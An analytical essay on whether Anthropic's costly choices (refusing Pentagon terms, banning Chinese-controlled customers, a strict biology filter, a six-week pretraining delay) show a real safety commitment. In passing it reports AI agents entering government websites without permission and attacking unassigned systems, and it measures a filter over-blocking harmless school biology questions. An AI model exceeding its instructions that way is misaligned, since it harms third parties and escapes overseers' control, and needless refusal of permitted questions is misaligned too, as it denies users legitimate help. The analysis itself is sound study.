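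Anthropic's most certain loss was its existing agreement with the Pentagon. If the Pentagon was spending the $200m evenly over two years, about $140m remained unspent in late February. Anthropic also stood to lose future defence work. Its head of public-sector sales told the court in March that existing and expected Pentagon contracts were worth more than $150m a year, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

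Anthropic could at least partly foresee the blacklisting, because Hegseth had threatened it two days before Amodei refused. But it had reasons to think he might be bluffing. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that, until shortly before the dispute, Anthropic had supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. No American company had ever been designated a supply-chain risk, and Amodei pointed out that Hegseth's two threats were contradictory, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other treated it as essential. Anthropic also had Mythos, which the government was likely to want.

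The table shows how much the expected loss depends on whether Anthropic believed the threat. Its chief financial officer estimated in March that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", so the table uses $2bn for the worst outcome. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Outcome of refusing | Revenue lost in the first year | Chance if Hegseth seemed to be bluffing | Chance if he seemed serious |
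|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon compromises | $0 | 50% | 10% |
| Anthropic loses its defence contracts | $150m | 40% | 30% |
| The government carries out the full threat | $2bn | 10% | 60% |
| **Expected loss** | | **$260m** | **$1.2bn** |

If half of that revenue would have been profit, Anthropic expected to lose between $130m and $620m in profit in the first year. An opportunistic developer might have accepted that loss to improve its image. If the company was worth half as much in February as in May, and full trust was worth 1% of its value, an opportunist that observers thought had a 50% chance of being committed would have given up to $2.4bn to convince them that it was.

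But by the same arithmetic, opportunistic rivals of similar value should have refused too, and none of the big ones did. So the reward for this refusal was probably well below 1% of a company's value. Taking a stand against the Pentagon impresses some customers but puts off others, and it angers the officials who regulate the industry. A smaller reward makes the refusal better evidence that Anthropic can be trusted.

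### What the refusal went on to cost

Anthropic's executives gave the court several examples of lost or threatened business. A partner switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, costing Anthropic more than $100m in expected sales. The dispute also disrupted negotiations worth about $180m with financial institutions, put a $15m contract on hold and led another customer to halve a $10m contract. These add up to about $300m, but 60% of that was from the disrupted negotiations, which might still have succeeded. More than 100 business customers also asked Anthropic what the dispute meant for them.

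The executives were asking a judge for urgent help, so they had a reason to describe the harm in strong terms. Four days earlier, Amodei had reassured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation did not affect the "vast majority" of them. Both statements could be true, because he was describing the designation's legal scope and they were estimating how nervous customers would behave. Still, outsiders who quote only the court filings will overestimate the damage.

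Lin's order in March limited that damage, and Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the following quarter. It could have grown faster without the dispute, and Reuters reports that Anthropic estimates the lost business in the billions. But when the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

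Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, Nolan reports, and says customers may delay or forgo purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts. A company's lawyers tend to list every plausible risk, so investors can't infer from the warning how much Anthropic will lose. But it shows that eight months after the refusal, the company still considered the dispute large enough to matter to investors.

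Anthropic also faced legal risks that are hard to quantify. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Amodei promised to keep supplying the models at nominal cost for as long as the military needed them and the government allowed it.

Anthropic's decision to hold out after the government acted is further evidence, because by then the company knew far more about how much its position would hurt it. But giving in might not have helped at that point. Hegseth had called his decision final, and the government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever contract it signed. After March 26, Lin's order also protected the company from much of the harm. The strongest evidence therefore comes from the month before that order, when talks were continuing and Anthropic still did not accept the Pentagon's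 terms.

### What Anthropic gained

On February 28, the day after the break with the Pentagon, Claude overtook ChatGPT to reach the top of Apple's ranking of free US apps, Booth reported. The ranking does not show how many new users later paid. At $20 a month per subscriber, Anthropic would have needed about 625,000 new subscribers for a year to replace $150m of defence revenue, and more than 8 million to replace $2bn. The first number is plausible for an app that overtook ChatGPT, but the second would require a lasting shift in the market.

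The refusal also won support from people Anthropic might want to hire. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and technology trade associations also supported the company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief for the government in that case. The briefs don't show how many people joined Anthropic because of the dispute, but a few dozen sought-after researchers would be valuable to a frontier developer.

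Anthropic could have expected some of this. The dispute had been in the news since January, and a company known for safety could predict that many of its users and staff would approve. But it could hardly have expected OpenAI to announce its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. The Decoder describes a swift backlash against OpenAI, in which users rallied to Claude. The jump in the app rankings was therefore partly luck. Observers should judge Anthropic by the gains and losses it could have expected, so the lucky part of the jump should not lower their opinion of it.

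The more predictable benefit for Anthropic was avoiding a staff revolt. When Google was negotiating with the Pentagon in April, more than 560 of its employees signed an open letter urging it to refuse, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google could withstand the protest, since most of its business has nothing to do with AI safety. Anthropic had recruited many people by promising to be careful, so if it had given in, it might have lost staff it could not easily replace. An opportunist running Anthropic would have taken this risk into account.

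Lin's ruling makes it harder to tell how much Anthropic lost by refusing and how much by publicizing the refusal. If she is right that the government was punishing Anthropic's public criticism, a quiet refusal might have lost the company only the contracts. Amodei invited both the punishment and the praise by publishing his refusal. A developer that cared only about how the military used its model had less need to go public, although one that also wanted Congress to change the law would have had good reason to. The government maintained that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had said nothing.

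### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27, the day the deadline expired. xAI also had a deal for classified work by the time Google signed one in late April. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms, and only Anthropic refused. The published details of the OpenAI and Google agreements differ in several ways from Anthropic's old terms.

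| | Anthropic's old terms | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Permitted uses, with listed exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No deliberate surveillance, including with purchased data | Should not happen without appropriate human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Not where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Should not happen without appropriate human oversight |
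| Technical safeguards | Anthropic cannot see or control military use | OpenAI runs its own safeguards in the cloud | Google adjusts its filters at the government's request |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues that the company's deal protects people better than Anthropic's did. OpenAI keeps its models in the cloud, where it can run classifiers to detect forbidden uses, and has staff with security clearance working alongside the military. Anthropic's limits existed only in its contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them or seeing how the Pentagon used Claude. A developer could reasonably accept looser limits in exchange for being able to check whether they are followed.

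The weakness of OpenAI's deal is that its limit on weapons depends partly on the Pentagon's own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the government cannot loosen the limit by changing them. OpenAI added the surveillance wording on purchased data on March 2, four days after Amodei complained publicly about that gap. OpenAI said the Pentagon had shared its aims throughout. If so, Anthropic might have obtained similar wording with more patience, but the Pentagon may also have agreed because of Anthropic's refusal and the anger of OpenAI's users.

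Google's contract gives it less control. Under the contract, Google has no right to veto "lawful government operational decision-making", Tom's Hardware reported. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said Google was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google said it was proud to support national security. But after an internal ethics review, it had pulled out of a $100m Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, so it too was willing to pass up some military money.

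The best argument for signing is that elected governments should decide how their armed forces use AI, because Americans can vote out a president but not Amodei. Joel Thayer of AFPI accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but says it should not embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". OpenAI also justified its deal by saying that AI companies need to work with the democratic process. It told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation, and asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms.

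Amodei agreed that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company that declines to sell something is not vetoing its use if the customer can buy it elsewhere. This argument was weaker while Claude was the only AI system in the classified cloud, because the Pentagon could not replace it immediately, but it became stronger as each rival signed with the Pentagon.

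A committed developer might therefore sign because it believes governments should set the limits. The rivals were also deciding whether to adopt limits in a new contract, while Anthropic would have had to abandon its existing limits, which would have done more damage to its reputation. And by April, Google had seen the government carry out its threat, so refusing looked more dangerous to Google than it had to Anthropic.

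### What kind of commitment it was

The refusal shows that Anthropic was willing to lose money over how a customer used its model. It is much weaker evidence that the company would slow down if it feared losing control of a model. In the same month, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development. Its argument about weapons rested partly on the reliability of its models, but the company was worried about mistakes on the battlefield, and it continued to support military uses such as offensive hacking and intelligence analysis.

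On most of the five questions, the refusal is stronger evidence than the Mythos delay. It was voluntary, and it kept a commitment, since Anthropic had already written both limits into its terms. The expected cost was probably hundreds of millions of dollars, partly offset by the loyalty of staff and users. Outsiders can verify the main events unusually well because the courts have published emails and testimony about the negotiations. Anthropic could have reversed its refusal, but it could not count on recovering the customers it had lost. On the fifth question, Anthropic's nearest rivals faced a similar demand and agreed to it.

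None of the three closest rivals refused. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary refusal and one acceptance to the small sample, gives a 20% chance that an opportunist would refuse. An opportunist in Anthropic's position had more to lose by giving in than the rivals did, so the true figure could be as high as 45%. If 70% of committed developers would have refused, the likelihood ratio is between 1.6 and 3.5, and an observer who began at even odds should now be 61% to 78% confident that Anthropic is committed to limits on use. If OpenAI or Google signed because they sincerely believed that governments should decide, 70% is too high. At 50%, the observer's confidence falls to between 53% and 71%.

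## Turning away paying users: Chinese-controlled firms and blocked biology questions

Anthropic also gives up revenue, with no set end date, by refusing to sell to companies controlled from China and by blocking many biology questions to its strongest public model, including harmless ones. Amodei listed both policies in October 2026 among decisions that had cost the company commercially. These are instalment costs in Quek's sense, so an opportunist would have to keep giving up the revenue every month, but could also quietly drop the policies.

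### The ban on Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic's terms of service already excluded China, but Chinese companies were using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the exclusion to any company under Chinese control, wherever it operates. The rule applies if, for example, firms headquartered in China own more than 50% of the company, directly or indirectly. The Decoder named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies that might lose access, and cited a Financial Times report on the growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore.

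TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the ban's possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei wrote in his February 2026 statement on the Pentagon dispute, published by Anthropic, that the company had forgone "several hundred million dollars". He did not say over what period, and outsiders cannot check the figure.

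If the ban cost $300m a year when it began, that was about 5% of Anthropic's revenue at the time. At the third-quarter 2026 revenue rate, the same share would be about $3.6bn a year. The net cost is probably much lower, because Anthropic was short of chips in 2026 and could sell the same computing power to other customers.

### Enforcement and evasion

*Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) described reports that the Chinese companies Ant Group and ByteDance had got round the ban by using overseas entities and cloud services to reach Claude. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, some companies went through Microsoft's Azure cloud or hid their location with VPNs. Anthropic responded by expanding its detection systems and closing accounts.

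Individuals can buy access from resellers. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reported in October that this trade was growing rapidly. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were in the business.

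Anthropic began checking some users' identities in April 2026 and may ask for a government ID and a selfie. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*, users reported different outcomes after an updated policy took effect on November 12. One said Anthropic had accepted a Chinese passport but later revoked access, while others said they kept their accounts after similar checks. Anthropic had not published how many users it had checked or how many accounts it had closed.

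Anthropic is still paid for the accounts that resellers buy. An opportunistic developer might therefore announce a strict ban, enforce it loosely, and get credit for the ban while keeping much of the revenue. Closing paying accounts is better evidence of Anthropic's commitment than announcing the ban was. But Anthropic may also have commercial reasons to close them, since it could lose money on a flat-price subscription that a reseller shares among many heavy users.

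### Copying, and favour in Washington

Anthropic justified the ban on commercial as well as military grounds, saying in its announcement that Chinese companies could distil Claude to build competing models. In June 2026, it accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of copying its models in this way on a massive scale, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026).

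The rule also covers companies that have no plans to build a model, so fear of copying does not fully explain it. A Chinese-owned retailer in Singapore that wants Claude to answer customers' emails is no threat to Anthropic's lead. But a developer cannot easily tell which subsidiaries would pass Claude's answers on to a parent company, so even an opportunist might prefer a broad ban to checking each customer.

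The ban also gave Anthropic an example to cite in Washington. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted that Amodei had publicly called for technology sanctions on China, and his argument would have looked weak if Anthropic sold to Chinese groups. In February, he cited the lost revenue while defending Anthropic's patriotism against the Pentagon. The government blacklisted the company anyway, so the ban did not win it much favour. But Anthropic could not have known that in September 2025, when political goodwill was a plausible reward.

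In a statement on American AI leadership, Anthropic described itself as the only frontier developer that restricted sales to Chinese-controlled companies. It is unclear whether a rival has since adopted a similar ownership rule. Mowshowitz says OpenAI has stopped supporting limits on AI chip exports to China, while Anthropic still supports them.

The ban is also better evidence of Anthropic's view of China than of its concern for safety. A developer that cared a great deal about AI accidents might still sell to Chinese firms, for example because it thought that cutting them off would make cooperation between the US and China harder.

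### Why a strict biology filter blocks harmless questions

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model, because the company had concluded that Fable could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why dangerous work is hard to distinguish from medicine. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom.

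A filter can miss a dangerous request or block a harmless one, and a developer that adjusts a given filter to make one mistake less often will make the other more often. Suppose users send a million biology requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and the developer can choose between two settings.

| | Strict setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests missed | 2 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
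| Harmless requests blocked | 499,950 (50%) | 49,995 (5%) |

The strict setting stops 18 more dangerous requests a day and blocks about 450,000 more harmless ones, or 25,000 for each extra dangerous request. If the developer loses 10 cents in profit on every wrongly blocked request, it gives up $2,500 for each extra dangerous request it stops.

If one dangerous request in 100 million leads to an attack that does $1 trillion of damage, stopping a dangerous request is worth $10,000 to society, and a developer that cared about all the harm would choose the strict setting. A developer that expected to bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost sales, would value stopping a request at $1,000 and choose the looser setting. So the strictness of a filter can show how much a developer cares about harm to others.

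The result depends on how likely a dangerous request is to lead to such an attack, which nobody knows. If only one in a billion did, the strict setting would not be justified even for a developer that cared about everyone. An anonymous biologist makes a similar complaint in Cremieux Recueil's *Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio* (2026), arguing that since every technology has good and bad uses, Anthropic must show that AI in biology is unusually harmful relative to its benefits, and that its public research does not show this.

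Anthropic has since offered some evidence of real misuse. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the company had blocked scientists whose work with Claude "could support biological weapons development". But Anthropic does not know whether the scientists meant to make a weapon, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*.

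### What outsiders can measure

Anyone with an account can measure over-blocking by asking harmless questions. For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside tester gave Fable 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 the same 120 questions from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions. Opus answered all of them, while Fable's filter blocked 43 (36%).

| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
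|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The tester emphasised that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, but with 15 questions in each subject, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The high overall rate in biology, chemistry and medicine is much less likely to be due to chance. These results are consistent with Anthropic's report at launch that the filter blocked under 5% of sessions on average, because most people don't use Claude for biology.

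Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were "overly conservative", and Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined the company, said they were "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Silicon Canals.

In August Anthropic reported that an update had cut the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85%. In the example, this would reduce the harmless requests blocked each day from about 500,000 to 75,000. The filter would be better if it still missed only two dangerous requests in 100, but if it now missed 15, Anthropic would have made customers happier by making the public less safe. The company said it had retrained the classifier and confirmed that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but it did not publish the share it missed. Outsiders would struggle to measure that share, because they would need a set of truly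 dangerous questions and experts to judge the answers.

They also cannot count the customers Anthropic lost, because a drug company that picks another supplier rarely announces why. If biologists would have spent the equivalent of 1% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue on Fable, and half of that went to rivals because of the filter, the loss would be $85m a quarter. The true figure could be several times larger or smaller. Constantin reports Amodei's claim that rivals sometimes use the strict safeguards as a selling point against Anthropic. If customers confirmed this, it would be good evidence that the filter loses Anthropic sales.

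### Vetted researchers and rivals' filters

The August update helped students, patients and doctors more than professional biologists. Fable still diverted requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that researchers could not yet use it for professional biology or drug development. That month, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions but told biologists and chemists that they would still be limited to its Opus models.

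Anthropic also offers models with looser biology safeguards to researchers whose credentials it has checked, through its Life Sciences Verification Program. By August it had enrolled the first participants in a programme, developed with the US government, that gives life scientists access to Mythos-class models. The company clearly wants life scientists' business. *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes Anthropic's own drug discovery projects and its partnerships with six organisations, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb.

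Vetting reduces the revenue Anthropic loses to the filter. A large drug company can handle the paperwork and is worth the effort of checking, while a student or a small laboratory may give up, so the sales Anthropic recovers are likely to be the most valuable ones. This is a sensible way to reduce risk, but it means Anthropic sacrifices less, which makes the filter weaker evidence that the company can be trusted.

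Even the very broad filter at launch may have cost Anthropic less than the alternative, which the company said was to hold Fable back for weeks or months while it built a more precise one. An opportunist would also rather annoy biologists than delay sales to everyone else. The continued block on professional work is better evidence, because by August the company could have loosened it further without delaying anything. Mowshowitz calls the filtering "crazy aggressive" and accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were costly, but he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

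This evidence lacks a comparison with OpenAI and Google. Amodei's remark about rival salespeople suggests that their filters are looser, but he has an interest in saying so. Putting the same 120 questions to OpenAI's and Google's models would cost very little. If their filters also blocked a third of the questions, observers could learn almost nothing about Anthropic's character from its strictness. If they blocked far fewer, and the models had similar biological abilities, that would suggest a frontier developer can sell such a model without accepting so many complaints.

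The companies' joint lobbying does not fill that gap. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft AI signed a public letter asking Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic materials that could be used in bioweapons. Screening would burden the companies that sell these materials, so an AI developer would give up almost nothing by signing.

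### When a continuing cost is better evidence

An opportunist can accept one expensive decision, but a continuing cost gives it a new reason to back out every month. Suppose a committed developer has a 2% chance of dropping a costly restriction each month, and an opportunist has a 10% chance. A committed developer is then only 1.09 times as likely as an opportunist to keep the restriction for one month. Over a year, the chance of keeping it is 78% for the committed developer and 28% for the opportunist, a ratio of 2.8. An observer who began at even odds should now be 74% confident that the developer is committed.

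This calculation treats every month as an independent test. But if nothing changes, an opportunist that found the restriction worthwhile in January will still find it worthwhile in February, so the extra month adds little evidence. Keeping a restriction is a better test when its costs have grown or its rewards have shrunk. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies has been through such a change. A year later, the company was much larger and had fallen out with the administration it might have hoped to please, yet it tightened enforcement. By then, however, it also had more reason to prove its loyalty to the United States, which could explain the tighter enforcement.

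Observers also need to notice when a developer relaxes a filter. If they miss half of all relaxations, the ratio for an apparently unbroken year falls from 2.8 to 1.4, and their confidence should rise only to 58%. A developer can change a filter on its own servers without changing the model or telling anyone. Fable 5 launched with hidden limits on requests about building advanced AI. After protests, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". The company announced its August change to the biology filter, which users would have welcomed, but it would have less reason to announce that it was letting more dangerous requests through.

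Repeating the 120-question test every month would show changes in over-blocking, but not whether a better filter or a looser one had caused them. The ban is harder to monitor because Anthropic could assign fewer people to detecting hidden owners, and outsiders might learn of it only if the trade in Beijing grew.

### The five questions

| | Ban on Chinese-controlled companies | Biology filter |
|---|---|---|
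| Was it voluntary? | Yes, since Anthropic chose a rule based on ownership | Mostly, though fear of lawsuits and government action would push any developer towards some filter |
| What was the net cost? | Hundreds of millions of dollars by Anthropic's account, less the value of scarce chips and protection from copying | Unknown, and falling as Anthropic vets more researchers |
| Who could verify it? | Outsiders can see the rule and some closed accounts, but not the lost contracts | Anyone can measure over-blocking, but not missed dangers or lost sales |
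| Can Anthropic undo it? | Yes, and weaker enforcement would be hard to see | Yes, within days and without an announcement |
| What did rivals do? | None had a similar rule when Anthropic introduced it | Unclear without the same test on their models |

Perhaps 60% of committed developers and 40% of opportunists would have adopted and kept the ban on Chinese-controlled firms, given that it helps protect against copying. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and the probability that the developer is committed rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The 60% figure is especially uncertain, because developers who care about safety could disagree about whether to sell to Chinese firms.

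For the biology filter, suppose 75% of committed developers would have continued to block professional research after the August update. If OpenAI and Google turn out to be about as strict, perhaps 60% of opportunists would have done the same, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.25. If both are much looser despite having similarly capable models, 30% is more plausible and the ratio is 2.5. An observer who began at even odds should therefore put the probability that Anthropic is committed between 0.56 and 0.71. A few hours of testing on rival models could narrow that range.

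## Delaying training: the six-week postponement of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of data. Unlike bans on customers and filters on questions, which apply to models already built, the postponement affected a model that had yet to be built. Anthropic had once promised to stop training in some circumstances, but it had withdrawn that promise nine months before the announcement.

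### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic wrote in its original scaling policy of September 2023 that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. It also publicly promised not to build or release any model that could cause a catastrophe until it had measures that kept the risks acceptable.

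The promise had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces it through the policy's versions. At first Anthropic could relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a catastrophe. From the second version on, it could relax them if any competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under that rule, an opportunist could have trained as fast as its rivals and still claimed to have kept the promise. But the exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic let people believe that the promise was binding.

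Version 3, published on February 24, 2026, contains no promise to pause. Anthropic now lists the precautions it will take whatever its competitors do, most of which it already had, and separately recommends stronger ones for the whole industry. Protecting model weights from theft by governments is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety work, but describes its contents as "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards" rather than hard commitments. In Fearon's terms, Anthropic had untied its hands, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that a board member contrasted the new approach with tying the company to the mast.

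Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the results were weak grounds for asking other companies to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might not be able to provide the strictest safeguards alone, because the research organisation RAND had found that security against the most capable attackers was "currently not possible". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition".

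Williams and Freund were at first unhappy with the change but came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception while arguing that its models added little risk. They thought it more honest to drop a promise that the company was unlikely to keep. But Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that many now expected it to make some effort on safety but not enough to interfere much with its business.

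### A call for everyone to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that the whole industry should improve its models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

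He proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Slowing down required everyone else to take part, and even then it would not "mean halting model training or technical progress".

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all said they agreed. They gave up nothing by saying so, because none of them had to slow down until the others did. A developer that was behind would gain if the leaders slowed. Opportunists and committed developers would both welcome such a proposal, so the likelihood ratio for agreeing is close to one.

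However, OpenAI not only agreed but had already halted training of an advanced model in August over security and alignment concerns, as Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*. In late September it paused training of its most advanced models again, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. A week later it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Anthropic's closest rival had delayed both training and a release two months before Anthropic announced its own delay.

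Anthropic's October prospectus gave investors little reason to expect a postponement. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company said it would accept embedded evaluators but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. It also said that its business plan depended on "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

### What Anthropic announced

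In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he announced that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time, and had therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He wrote on the last day of November, so the delay had already begun or was about to.

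Some news reports confused the postponement with a separate measure. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, because the classifiers that block misuse were not yet good enough. The six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic has not started to train, although *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described it as a delay to a public release. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that customers can still buy all the current models.

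Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei called this waiting period an experiment and said it might be extended. He wants Congress to require a longer wait, 60 to 90 days, of every frontier developer.

Research on new models continues, but with fewer people. Amodei said that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Most of the first group came from the teams that train models and run them efficiently, and their moves are indefinite. Outsiders have only Amodei's word for these numbers, but more than 100 employees know whether they are true.

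The staff moves are harder to explain as publicity than the delay. If a training run were late for an ordinary reason, a developer could lend its idle engineers to the safety teams for six weeks and lose almost nothing. An indefinite move, however, slows the work that Anthropic told investors its business depends on. Checking whether the staff are still in their new jobs after training starts will therefore give better evidence than the announcement.

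### Six weeks for Anthropic, three days for AI

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. He added that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and six weeks would use up 12% to 23% of that lead.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, instead measured the delay by how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

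The estimate is so small because Anthropic is still doing research. While the training run waits, researchers can keep improving their methods with the models and chips they have, and a run that starts in January can use what they find. They lose only six weeks of help from the new model. If that help would have made their research 6% faster, losing it for 42 days would set them back by about 2.5 days. This calculation is far simpler than the AI Futures Project's model, but it shows how postponing a training run by weeks can delay research by only days.

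The 14-day wait is shorter, but Lifland estimates that it would slow progress more if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research. The delays would add up because the wait applies to every new model. Full automation of AI research would come a median of about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. If developers applied a wait of 60 to 90 days to every small improvement, the first milestone would come about 2 months later and the second 3.5 to 5 months later. Lifland stresses that all of these figures are very uncertain.

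A postponement can improve safety even if it barely delays dangerous capabilities. Amodei's stated purpose was to protect the next model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. If thieves would otherwise have stolen the weights in December, better security is valuable even if the technology arrives only three days later. The AI Futures estimate therefore shows only that the postponement does little to slow AI down.

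### What the delay could cost in sales

The effect on Anthropic's profits depends mostly on when the new model would have gone on sale and what competitors release in the meantime. Suppose the model raises weekly sales by a tenth from the third-quarter rate of about $1.3bn, and half of the extra revenue is profit.

| What happens to the launch | Profit lost |
|---|---|
| It goes ahead on the original date, because other work would have held it up anyway | $0 |
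| It comes six weeks late | $0.4bn |
| It comes six weeks late, and a rival takes 2% of a year's sales in the meantime | $1.1bn |

The postponement could delay dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days in all three cases. Customers care which company has the best product this month, but AI research as a whole continues whether or not Anthropic launches on time. A delay that barely slows progress can therefore be expensive for a developer or cost it almost nothing.

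The delay could quite plausibly cost Anthropic $0. Anthropic says its classifiers are not yet good enough for the models it has already trained. If a more capable model would have had to wait for better classifiers anyway, training it six weeks later may not postpone its launch. Anthropic also ran less risk of losing customers to OpenAI, its closest rival, because OpenAI had already lost time to its own pauses. RogerDearnaley made this point in a comment on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, estimating that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn.

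The three measures cost Anthropic different things.

| Measure | What Anthropic gives up | Effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponing pretraining | Perhaps some sales in 2027 | 2 to 3 days | Very little |
| Pausing general releases | Sales now, for as long as the pause lasts | Probably small, since staff can still use the models | Whether new models go on sale |
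| Waiting 14 days | Speed in research | About 2 to 4 weeks, if Anthropic keeps it up | Nothing without inside access |

The release pause is probably the most expensive of the three at first. On the same assumptions, keeping a finished model off the market costs $65m a week in profit, and Anthropic has not said when the pause will end. But as in the Mythos case, the threat of lawsuits and government action would give even an opportunist reason to pause releases.

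### Shareholders, protesters and a new Congress

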